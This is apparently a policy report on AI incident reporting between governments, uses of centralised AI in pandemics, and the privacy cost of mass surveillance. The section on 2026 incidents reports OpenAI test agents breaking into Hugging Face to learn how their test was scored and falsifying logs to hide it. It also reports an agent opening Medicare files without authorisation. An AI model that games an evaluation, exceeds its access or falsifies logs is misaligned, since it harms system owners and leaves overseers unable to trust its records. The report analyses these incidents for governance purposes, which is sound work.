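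### The health regulations and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a more precise threshold. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

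If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification regardless. The government has up to 48 hours to assess the event, and the 24 hours begin once it has done so. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, and the government must then give a first reply within 24 hours.

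This second route mattered at the start of COVID-19. The WHO picked up online reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China sent details of 44 cases on 3 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisers had failed to agree on whether to recommend one.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed these events in 2021. It found the alert system too slow and concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It also called that February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. A separate WHO review committee put much of the blame on countries that had not met their existing obligations, especially those on preparedness. A faster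 alert for AI incidents would likewise achieve little if the governments that received it had no plan for acting on it.

### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, so they could have misled even a careful investigator.

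Another OpenAI agent had already opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The timeline compares these events with what might have happened if developers and victims had 24 hours to tell their government about a serious incident, and governments had another 24 hours to tell affected states.

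| Date in 2026 | What happened | With a notification duty |
|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | Australia learns within two days of OpenAI noticing |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face tells the authorities within a day of detecting the attack, and they ask AI developers to check their systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The authorities may already know |
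| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | The US government knows by 21 July and affected states by 22 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | Governments have had early findings for about five weeks |
| September | Australia learns of the June breach | Australia may have known for three months |

The reporting duty would have made the biggest difference in the Australian case, but only if OpenAI noticed the breach at the time. A June alert would have let Australia check its other systems. It would also have shown, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents could get into systems they were not supposed to access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, so better monitoring would have helped more than a reporting deadline.

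Whether either incident would have reached a threshold depends on how states defined it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the Medicare breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That definition would probably exclude the Medicare breach. The US government might have considered the Hugging Face attack a domestic matter because both companies are American, even though people all over the world use the platform.

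A reporting threshold has to exclude most incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, or about 22 a day. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest, and the monitor misses incidents that companies don't disclose.

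States could adapt the four health questions to ask whether an incident caused or could soon cause serious harm, whether the AI acted outside its authorisation, whether it reached systems in another country, and whether that country could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. Two yes answers would again require notification. The Medicare breach would require notification based on the second and third questions, while a biased hiring program used in one country would not.

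Governments cannot alert each other to incidents that companies have not reported to them. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which would exclude a breach like the Australian one. The reports also go to a state office, while the federal government conducts American foreign policy.

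### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same text the next day but used "AI" instead of "SI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts.

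Neither the United States nor China defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The announcement contains no such limit and does not oblige either government to use the channel.

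The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it is not attacking. A call would help only if the caller could also send evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect such sensitive information.

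The AI channel between the United States and China may also depend on trade relations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the dialogue, can reach their presidents quickly. But the trade truce comes up for renewal in January, and if it collapses, the AI channel could end too. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open during a dispute, with a separate route to the leaders for incidents affecting nuclear command systems.

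Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little on incidents. Trump said afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent announced that the two leaders had reached an understanding about humans in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account promised, in general terms, more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

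The official dialogue was due to follow on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. It is unclear whether the officials met on 27 November or agreed on anything.

The Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed but the American and Chinese governments did not, is more specific about what should trigger an alert. ABC Color reports that its signatories promise better early warning of cyber incidents and possible loss of control, and that they also want common standards for assessing and communicating such incidents. But the promise does not specify whom a company should call or how soon. The two arrangements would complement each other if the Paris signatories wrote a definition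 and a form for reports, and the American and Chinese governments then used them.

### Response teams and shutdown orders

Computer security offers a model for an international response team. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers, and the US government funded the first computer emergency response team within weeks. Most richer countries now have such teams, which exchange warnings through an international association. The teams collect technical evidence, tell other possible victims what to look for and help them fix the flaws an attacker used.

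An AI team could do the same and try to reproduce the model's behaviour on an isolated copy. It could also ask every major developer whether its agents had contacted a particular target, which might have shortened the search after the Hugging Face attack. Poorer countries would gain the most because few have teams of their own. But the team would need the developer's records and permission to work in the affected country. A second 1986 nuclear convention, on assistance after accidents, lets a state ask for foreign help but leaves that state in charge of the work on its territory. States would probably insist on similar terms for AI.

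No international team or agency can order a company to shut down a model. The developer can stop it fastest by withdrawing its access to computers, and a cloud company can switch off the machines. The government of a country where either company operates may be able to compel it to act. If the European Commission used its power to withdraw a model from the EU market, a copy could still run elsewhere. Australia could block an American service at home, but an agent on American servers could still attack Australian computers. The UN Security Council could in theory demand a shutdown, but any permanent member could veto it.

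Aviation regulators have handled a similar division of authority. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States, where Boeing is based, followed on 13 March. Each country could act within its own airspace without waiting for the manufacturer's regulator. For AI, an affected state's order to suspend a model would have to take effect on computers abroad, so states would need to agree in advance to carry out one another's emergency requests. Such orders could be limited to a short period and open to review, because a hospital might depend on the same model that was attacking a bank. They would not stop a model whose weights people had already downloaded, or an agent that had copied itself to other machines.

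### Silence and confidential reporting

A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, lost customers and a government order to stop work. It may also reveal a weakness before fixing it. Governments worry about embarrassment and about giving a rival information on their best models. Reporting can bring punishment even when a country has done everything right. After South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

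Confidentiality removes some of these drawbacks. The health regulations generally let the WHO keep a notification from other governments until, for example, it confirms international spread or declares an emergency. Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and removed names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this excludes accidents and crimes. An AI scheme could similarly protect those who report promptly and honestly, while still letting victims claim compensation.

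Confidential reporting also carries risks. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell the government about software flaws within 48 hours. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers find flaws to exploit. A report sent to an intelligence agency could therefore help it attack the systems that the report was meant to protect. Victims should also be told about a breach even when the report is kept from others, since Australia went three months without knowing about the Medicare breach.

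States could set separate deadlines for informing affected governments and the public. Within 24 hours, governments would get the facts they needed to contain the incident. The public would get an account after the developer had fixed the flaw, with a set limit on the delay. The Paris Call's confidential whistleblower channels would let employees alert a regulator if managers delayed a report or never made one.

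## What centralised AI could add in a pandemic

An authority preparing for a pandemic could centralise compute, AI models and personal data. Pooled compute would give scientists access to powerful machines within days, and shared models would help countries with few specialists analyse a new virus. Most of the gains AI has shown so far come from compute and models, and few need a central store of personal data.

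Those gains are still modest. *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics* (Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature*, describes most of the newer uses as early research. It concludes that AI has not yet shown a clear advantage over existing methods.

### Early warning

The WHO looks for outbreaks with a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. Its software gathers news articles, official notices and other public reports in many languages, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by disease and place. Analysts decide which reports to follow up with governments. Since 2021 the WHO has also run a hub in Berlin that develops better methods for this work, none of which requires patients' names.

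The best-known AI warning came from BlueDot, a Canadian company. *Outbreak oracles* (Chumachenko, Kaur and Chen, 2025) reports that its software flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan days before the WHO alerted the public. But ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts, reported the cases on 30 December 2019, a day before the WHO picked up the news. The software therefore gained little time over people, and governments lost far more time after the alert.

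Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to track flu from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from official US figures on doctor visits and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some matched by coincidence, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. The tool then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

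Google revised the tool, but it still overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes part of the error to changes in Google's search engine. For example, Google began suggesting searches for flu treatments, which could raise the number of such searches even if no more people were ill.

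A simple projection from older official figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's tool. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The search data was therefore useful, but only as a supplement to ordinary reporting. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

More recent models use search data in a similar way. *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimated vaccine uptake in small areas of the United States one to two weeks before official reports. Such a model needs only totals for each area, so a health authority would not have to know who searched for what, although Google would still have that information.

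### Reading genomes and forecasting the spread

Scientists had a few thousand virus genomes in earlier epidemics and tens of millions during COVID-19. AI can identify sequences with unexpected mutations and estimate whether those mutations would help the virus evade antibodies. EVEscape, a model published in 2023 and trained only on sequences available before the pandemic, predicted the coronavirus's later mutations about as accurately as large laboratory experiments did.

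Analysts cannot tell which variant will spread just from knowing that a mutation evades antibodies, because spread also depends on people's behaviour and past infections. In their 2025 review, Kraemer and colleagues cite research in which data on the epidemic itself predicted the spread of variants better than evolutionary and immunological data did. Genome analysts can do this work without patients' identities, and usually need only the sequence, the sample's date and roughly where it came from.

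Shared models would help most in countries with few specialists. The 2026 paper by Kraemer and colleagues describes a tool, still in development, that guides local staff through genome analysis in ordinary language. It can run on a country's own computers, so the country could use a shared model without sending its data abroad.

Forecasters usually start with equations that track how many people can still catch a disease, have it now or have recovered. More detailed models simulate individuals and can take weeks to run. AI could reduce this to hours by learning to approximate their results. Speed matters because cases that double every three days grow fivefold in a week.

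PandemicLLM, which researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities published in 2025, forecasts trends in hospital admissions one to three weeks ahead. It combines case counts and virus genomes with information on public policy and population. According to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, it consistently outperformed the models in the US government's forecasting hub. But the researchers tested it on COVID-19 after years of data had accumulated, and much less data is available at the start of a new disease.

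In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) propose a single model trained on many diseases, which scientists could adapt to a new disease with little data. They acknowledge that epidemic modelling has not yet had a breakthrough like those in language or protein structure. Poor data would limit such a model too. If a country runs out of tests, for instance, its recorded cases fall even as infections rise. An authority that helped countries report totals in the same format might improve forecasts more than a better model would.

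### Designing vaccines and drugs

Scientists published the coronavirus genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Even if AI had designed it instantly, people would have received it at most two days sooner, because testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the 11 months. AI could save more time with an unfamiliar virus, since Moderna's design relied on years of research into related coronaviruses.

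In June 2022, 18 months after the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built around a protein that scientists had designed by computer. A Stanford-led team reported in 2025 that AI agents had designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments), two of which bound better to recent variants of the coronavirus. This laboratory result does not show that either would protect a patient.

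AI's clearest success against COVID-19 was finding a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used software that searches for links in medical research to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. A British trial of 8,156 hospital patients later found that 12 per cent of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not. BenevolentAI could suggest the drug using published research and a good model, but doctors needed the trial to know that it worked.

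### Diagnosis and trials

Patients' own records matter more in diagnosis, where AI had one of its worst failures of the pandemic. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for models that used chest scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

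Many COVID-19 detection models had learned to recognise where an image came from. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* explains that developers often took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another. A model could then score well by detecting differences between scanners or in how staff took the pictures. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later tested several models on data from a number of hospitals, and the results contradicted the high accuracy many developers had first reported.

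More scans in one database would not have solved this if each hospital had supplied scans of only sick or only healthy patients. Developers needed scans of both groups from the same hospitals, and a final test at hospitals that had not supplied training data. Hospitals could run that test themselves. They could also help train a model without pooling their patients' scans by using federated analysis, which sends the computation to the data.

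Clinical trials are the best reason to link personal records centrally, though the main example hardly depended on AI. RECOVERY, the British trial that tested baricitinib, enrolled patients across the country with short forms and followed them partly through national health records. By June 2020, about three months after it began, it had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 per cent. Patients or their representatives consented, so researchers did not need everyone's records.

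### Deciding who gets tests and supplies

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test. Eva learned from recent test results which groups were most likely to carry the virus, based on travellers' origin, age and sex. Its developers estimated that it found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. The government had to collect travel forms and test results centrally, but Eva needed only a few details about each person.

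Planners can answer other questions with totals or simulations. For example, simulations described in the 2026 paper by Kraemer and colleagues suggested that frequent rapid tests could reduce transmission more than less frequent laboratory tests, even though each rapid test misses more infections. Contact tracing, by contrast, depends on who met whom, but phone apps can do part of it without a central list of contacts.

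AI cannot settle which country should get scarce vaccines first, because that is a moral and political choice. In 2021 rich countries received most of the early doses because they had bought them in advance, under contracts that a better AI model would not have changed.

### What pooled compute achieved

In March 2020 IBM, the White House and US science agencies created the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week. Brase, Campbell and colleagues, who helped to run it, describe how it worked in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022). Members offered free computer time under a simple statement of intent, with no formal contract. Researchers applied through one website, experts judged their proposals, and a second group matched each successful project to a suitable machine. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project began two days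 later.

The consortium grew to 43 members with a combined 600 petaflops, or 6 × 10^17 operations per second. It supported more than 115 projects, and *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year* (Thomas, 2021) reports users in 17 countries. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2020 that the computing resources would have cost more than $1 billion commercially.

That much compute is now easier to find. An H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second at the high precision used in supercomputer ratings, so about 9,000 of them would match the consortium's peak. At $30,000 each, they would cost $270 million. The largest AI data centres have more than ten times as many chips, so a government could reserve enough compute for a similar effort through a contract with one cloud company, without a joint laboratory or a treaty.

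The consortium's results were mixed. One project used supercomputers to screen existing drugs and found three that stopped the live virus from infecting cells in the laboratory, two of which had entered clinical trials by 2022. Another modelled how to split one ventilator between patients. Projects on patient care could have saved lives most directly but did less well. Brase and colleagues attribute this to medical teams' lack of experience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data and weak links to front-line hospitals.

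One proposal is a permanent computing reserve, modelled on the US scheme under which airlines promise aircraft for emergencies. Members would sign agreements beforehand and hold regular exercises. The reserve would also support confidential work, because the consortium's rule that projects be open and publishable had made it less useful to drug companies. NSF's 2022 presentation *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* adds that data-sharing agreements should be in place before a crisis. Such agreements could give researchers faster access to patient data while leaving the records in hospitals.

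The table gives a rough judgement, based on these cases, of what each kind of centralisation could add.

| Stage | Pooled compute | Shared models | Personal data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Little | Useful for sorting reports in many languages | Not needed for public reports |
| Genome analysis | Useful for very large collections | Most useful where specialists are scarce | Not needed beyond a sample's date and area |
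| Forecasting | Useful for detailed simulations | Useful, especially if there are several | Seldom needed, since regional totals usually suffice |
| Vaccine and drug design | Very useful | Very useful | Not needed for most design work |
| Diagnosis | Little | Useful after tests at many hospitals | Scans needed, but hospitals can keep them |
| Trials | Little | Unproven | Participants' records needed, with consent |
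| Allocation | Little | Useful for planning | A few details needed for border testing |

### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

States find it hard to share even data that do not identify anyone. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens, to be negotiated later. Under the planned system, laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produced during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations.

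No country can sign the agreement until members finish the annex. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that richer countries want fast pathogen sharing, in some versions with anonymous access, and oppose requiring every user to sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries fear they would hand over their data and then wait for vaccines, as many did in 2021. Members also disagree about production licences and whether companies should pay a share of their revenue.

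At a meeting in September 2026, WHO members were still discussing which laboratories and sequence databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round of talks in November, they repeated their aim to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the Pandemic Agreement before it took effect.

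AI could make this bargain harder to enforce. If a company makes a vaccine from one sample, the country that supplied the sample can point to its contribution, but if a model trained on millions of sequences proposes the vaccine, nobody may be able to tell which sequences mattered. Negotiators could deal with this by charging for access to the whole database, whether or not a particular sequence led to a product.

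The United States, which had been the WHO's largest donor, left the organisation in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had already withdrawn from the talks on the annex. WHO members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the organisation had first proposed. The Pandemic Agreement will not bind the United States unless it joins, but American manufacturers could still sign contracts with the WHO.

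The withdrawal would also weaken any AI centre under the WHO. A centre that relied on American models could lose access to them during a pandemic, just as foreign users lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. It could keep openly available models on its own computers as a backup, even if they were less capable.

### Shared errors and dangerous models

Countries that rely on the same model all make the same mistakes. Suppose five countries use separate warning systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of missing an outbreak. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. With one shared system, that chance is 1 in 10. Real systems are less independent than this because they often use the same data, but some variety still makes it less likely that every country misses an outbreak.

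An error in one widely used AI model can affect patients at many hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. A central authority could catch such errors earlier if it paid for independent tests in many countries before a model was released.

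The authority could also host several competing models. Flu and COVID-19 forecasters already routinely combine predictions from different groups. The authority could provide the compute and a common test for all the models, so centralising compute would not require everyone to use the same one.

A model that is good at biology is also a hazard. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company reported that they had altered a model that normally avoids toxic molecules to search for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Making a poison or a virus takes much more than a design, but a better design could remove one of the obstacles.

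In 2025 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. The developers of the underlying models had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data to reduce the danger. A pandemic authority would probably want those viruses included, because a model trained without them would be less useful for designing a vaccine.

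A single site for such a model would attract spies, as a joint laboratory would, but it would be easier to guard than copies in a hundred laboratories. Scientists could send requests to the site and receive results without holding the model's weights, though the operators would still need to know who was asking and why. The computing consortium could approve projects within days partly because few could do much harm. For a dangerous biology model, the authority would have to vet laboratories before a pandemic began, including those in countries whose governments do not trust one another.

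## Surveillance and loss of privacy, and designs that reduce them

Vetting laboratories would not be enough if anyone with ordinary skills could make a virus that killed billions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) argues that some future invention may make mass killing this easy, and that only near-total surveillance might then prevent it. Health authorities asked for far less surveillance during COVID-19, but police and local officials in several countries still used pandemic systems for purposes unrelated to the disease.

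### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put it back. In one of his examples, five people with some training could spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion.

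Most ordinary precautions fail in this scenario. Scientists elsewhere could rediscover a secret, and a government cannot lock up materials that every workshop already has. Prison does not deter someone willing to die. The state would have to catch each attacker during the preparations, which would require watching everyone.

Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send recordings to computers that interpret them in real time. If the software found something suspicious, an officer would watch the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. A country that refused to take part, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, could end up sheltering the one attacker who needed to be stopped. He therefore pairs domestic surveillance with a global authority strong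 enough to make every state adopt it.

If the cost of monitoring fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring all 8 billion people in the world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of global GDP. The $140 figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Such a system would take years to build, but an attack might come with only days of warning. Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the danger, but he leaves open whether that would work in practice. He also declines to say whether such surveillance would be worth having overall. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of it, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable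 the hypothesis is.

### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That makes a catastrophe less likely, but in the worst cases a single person could cause one. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

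Bryan Caplan, another economist, had already argued that uniting the world against a catastrophe might be more dangerous than the catastrophe. In a book chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument that totalitarian regimes have so far ended through military defeat or a change of leader. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan explains that such a regime needs loyal successors, but that future leaders lose faith if they can see how people live in freer countries. A world government would leave no freer countries to see, and universal surveillance could help it identify disloyal potential successors.

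80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, puts the risk much lower than 5 per cent. Caplan admits that his figure involves guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over it. Bostrom has no firmer basis for judging how likely a black ball is, so nobody can say with confidence which danger is greater.

Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by starting with narrower measures, which Bostrom also lists. They could track key laboratory equipment, make biotechnology suppliers check their customers, and vet people who work with dangerous organisms. These measures would miss an attacker who needed none of those things, but they would monitor far fewer people and so raise far fewer false alarms.

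### How a good detector flags millions of innocent people

Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people are planning a mass attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 792 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about 1 in 10,000 of the people flagged would be a plotter.

Bostrom expects that if attackers had destroyed a few major cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This detector would flag 10,000 innocent people for every real plotter.

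| Detector | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check that wrongly flags 0.1% | 792 | 8 | 8 million | 10,100 |
| One check that wrongly flags 0.001% | 792 | 8 | 80,000 | 101 |
| Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 0.1% | 784 | 16 | 8,000 | 10 |

A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence, but it requires somebody to look into the lives of 8 million people, and it lets more plotters escape detection. If one missed plotter could kill billions, even the first check is far too weak, because its chance of catching all 800 is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,100.

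These figures also describe a single round of checks, but the freedom tag would run constantly. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people each day and its errors were independent, it would flag about 31 per cent of them at least once over a year. By contrast, one round of the same check on 100,000 laboratory staff, including 10 plotters, would probably flag all 10 and only about 100 innocent colleagues.

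### Legal limits and what happened to them in COVID-19

Human rights law lets governments restrict privacy in an emergency, but only if the measure is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm. Two further safeguards are meant to prevent function creep, the use of data or powers beyond their original purpose. A purpose limit restricts what officials may do with the data, and an expiry date ends the power unless lawmakers renew it.

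In March 2020 the Israeli government ordered the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, to trace people who had been near coronavirus carriers. The agency compared the locations of carriers' phones with those of other phones, and people it identified received text messages ordering them to quarantine. On 19 March the Supreme Court of Israel, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), barred the tracking until parliament could oversee it. In April, according to the Library of Congress (2020), the court ruled unanimously that the government needed legislation for the tracking, and by two to one that tracking journalists required a special procedure.

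The tracking stopped in June, but parliament passed a three-week law authorising it again in July as infections rose. CTV News' *Israeli court limits use of spy agency to track virus cases* reports that lawmakers repeatedly extended the law, while the details of how the agency obtained its information stayed secret.

Israel's state comptroller reported in October 2020 that only about 3.5 per cent of the people the Shin Bet's coronavirus tracking identified were infected, compared with 24 per cent of those whom human investigators found. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* reports that by mid-December investigators had become more effective, and use of the agency had fallen from 40–60 per cent of the time to 10 per cent. Supporters said that no civilian method could replace the Shin Bet, but these figures undermine the claim that tracking everyone was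 still necessary.

On 1 March 2021 the court gave the government two weeks to limit the tracking to coronavirus carriers who refused to answer investigators' questions. Lubell (2021) reported for Reuters that the judges feared a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) points out that they left the law itself in force. Parliament soon ended the programme, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli High Court Orders Gov’t to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (2021). The government revived it for a few days that November, when the Omicron variant appeared. The courts enforced the legal tests only after the Shin Bet had tracked the public for most of a year.

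Singapore's limit on the use of contact-tracing data was at first only a promise. Ministers said in 2020 that data from TraceTogether, the national contact-tracing system, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents had the app or an equivalent device, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal law. They had already sought it in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament restricted police access to seven kinds of serious crime, which narrowed police use of the data but also formally authorised it. The government deleted the data in 2023, except for some connected with the murder case.

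In China, a phone app gave each person a coloured health code, and a red code could keep them out of public buildings and off trains. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to the provincial capital to protest because they could not withdraw their savings, and their codes turned red. An official inquiry found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the authorities disciplined five people. The officials had used a tool for restricting the movement of infected people against protesters, and they did not need to learn anything from the health data to do so.

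Splitting control between organisations, as Bostrom suggests, can fail too. Germany's Luca app recorded visits to restaurants and encrypted the details so that the restaurant and the health office both had to release them. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall. The health office acted as if there had been an infection, the restaurant agreed to release its data, and the police got details of 21 people. German law allowed the data to be used only for infection control, and the authorities later apologised.

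Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use data from its COVIDSafe app for anything except contact tracing and a few closely related tasks. The law also required the government to delete the data when the program ended. But the app found only 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed, a public health benefit too small to justify the app's intrusion on privacy, even with strong legal protection.

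### Tracing contacts with and without a central list

In a centralised contact-tracing system, an infected person's phone sends the health authority a list of the phones it has been near, and the authority works out whom to warn. Singapore used this design. It helps epidemiologists see how a disease spreads, but it also lets the government learn who met whom.

The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, was decentralised:

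1. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, changes them often and stores the codes it receives from other phones.
2. A user who tests positive can agree to share the codes that their own phone sent out.
3. Every other phone downloads these codes and compares them with the ones it has stored.
4. If a phone finds a match that was close and long enough, it warns its owner.

According to *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact*, the app generally counted an encounter as high-risk if someone spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of an infected person. It also considered how infectious that person was likely to have been that day.

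British officials had first tried a centralised app on the Isle of Wight. They dropped it in June 2020, largely because it could not reliably detect iPhones, on which Apple limits what apps may do in the background. Apple and Google had built a system that avoided this problem, but they allowed only decentralised apps to use it, so the two companies did more than parliament to determine how much information the government would get.

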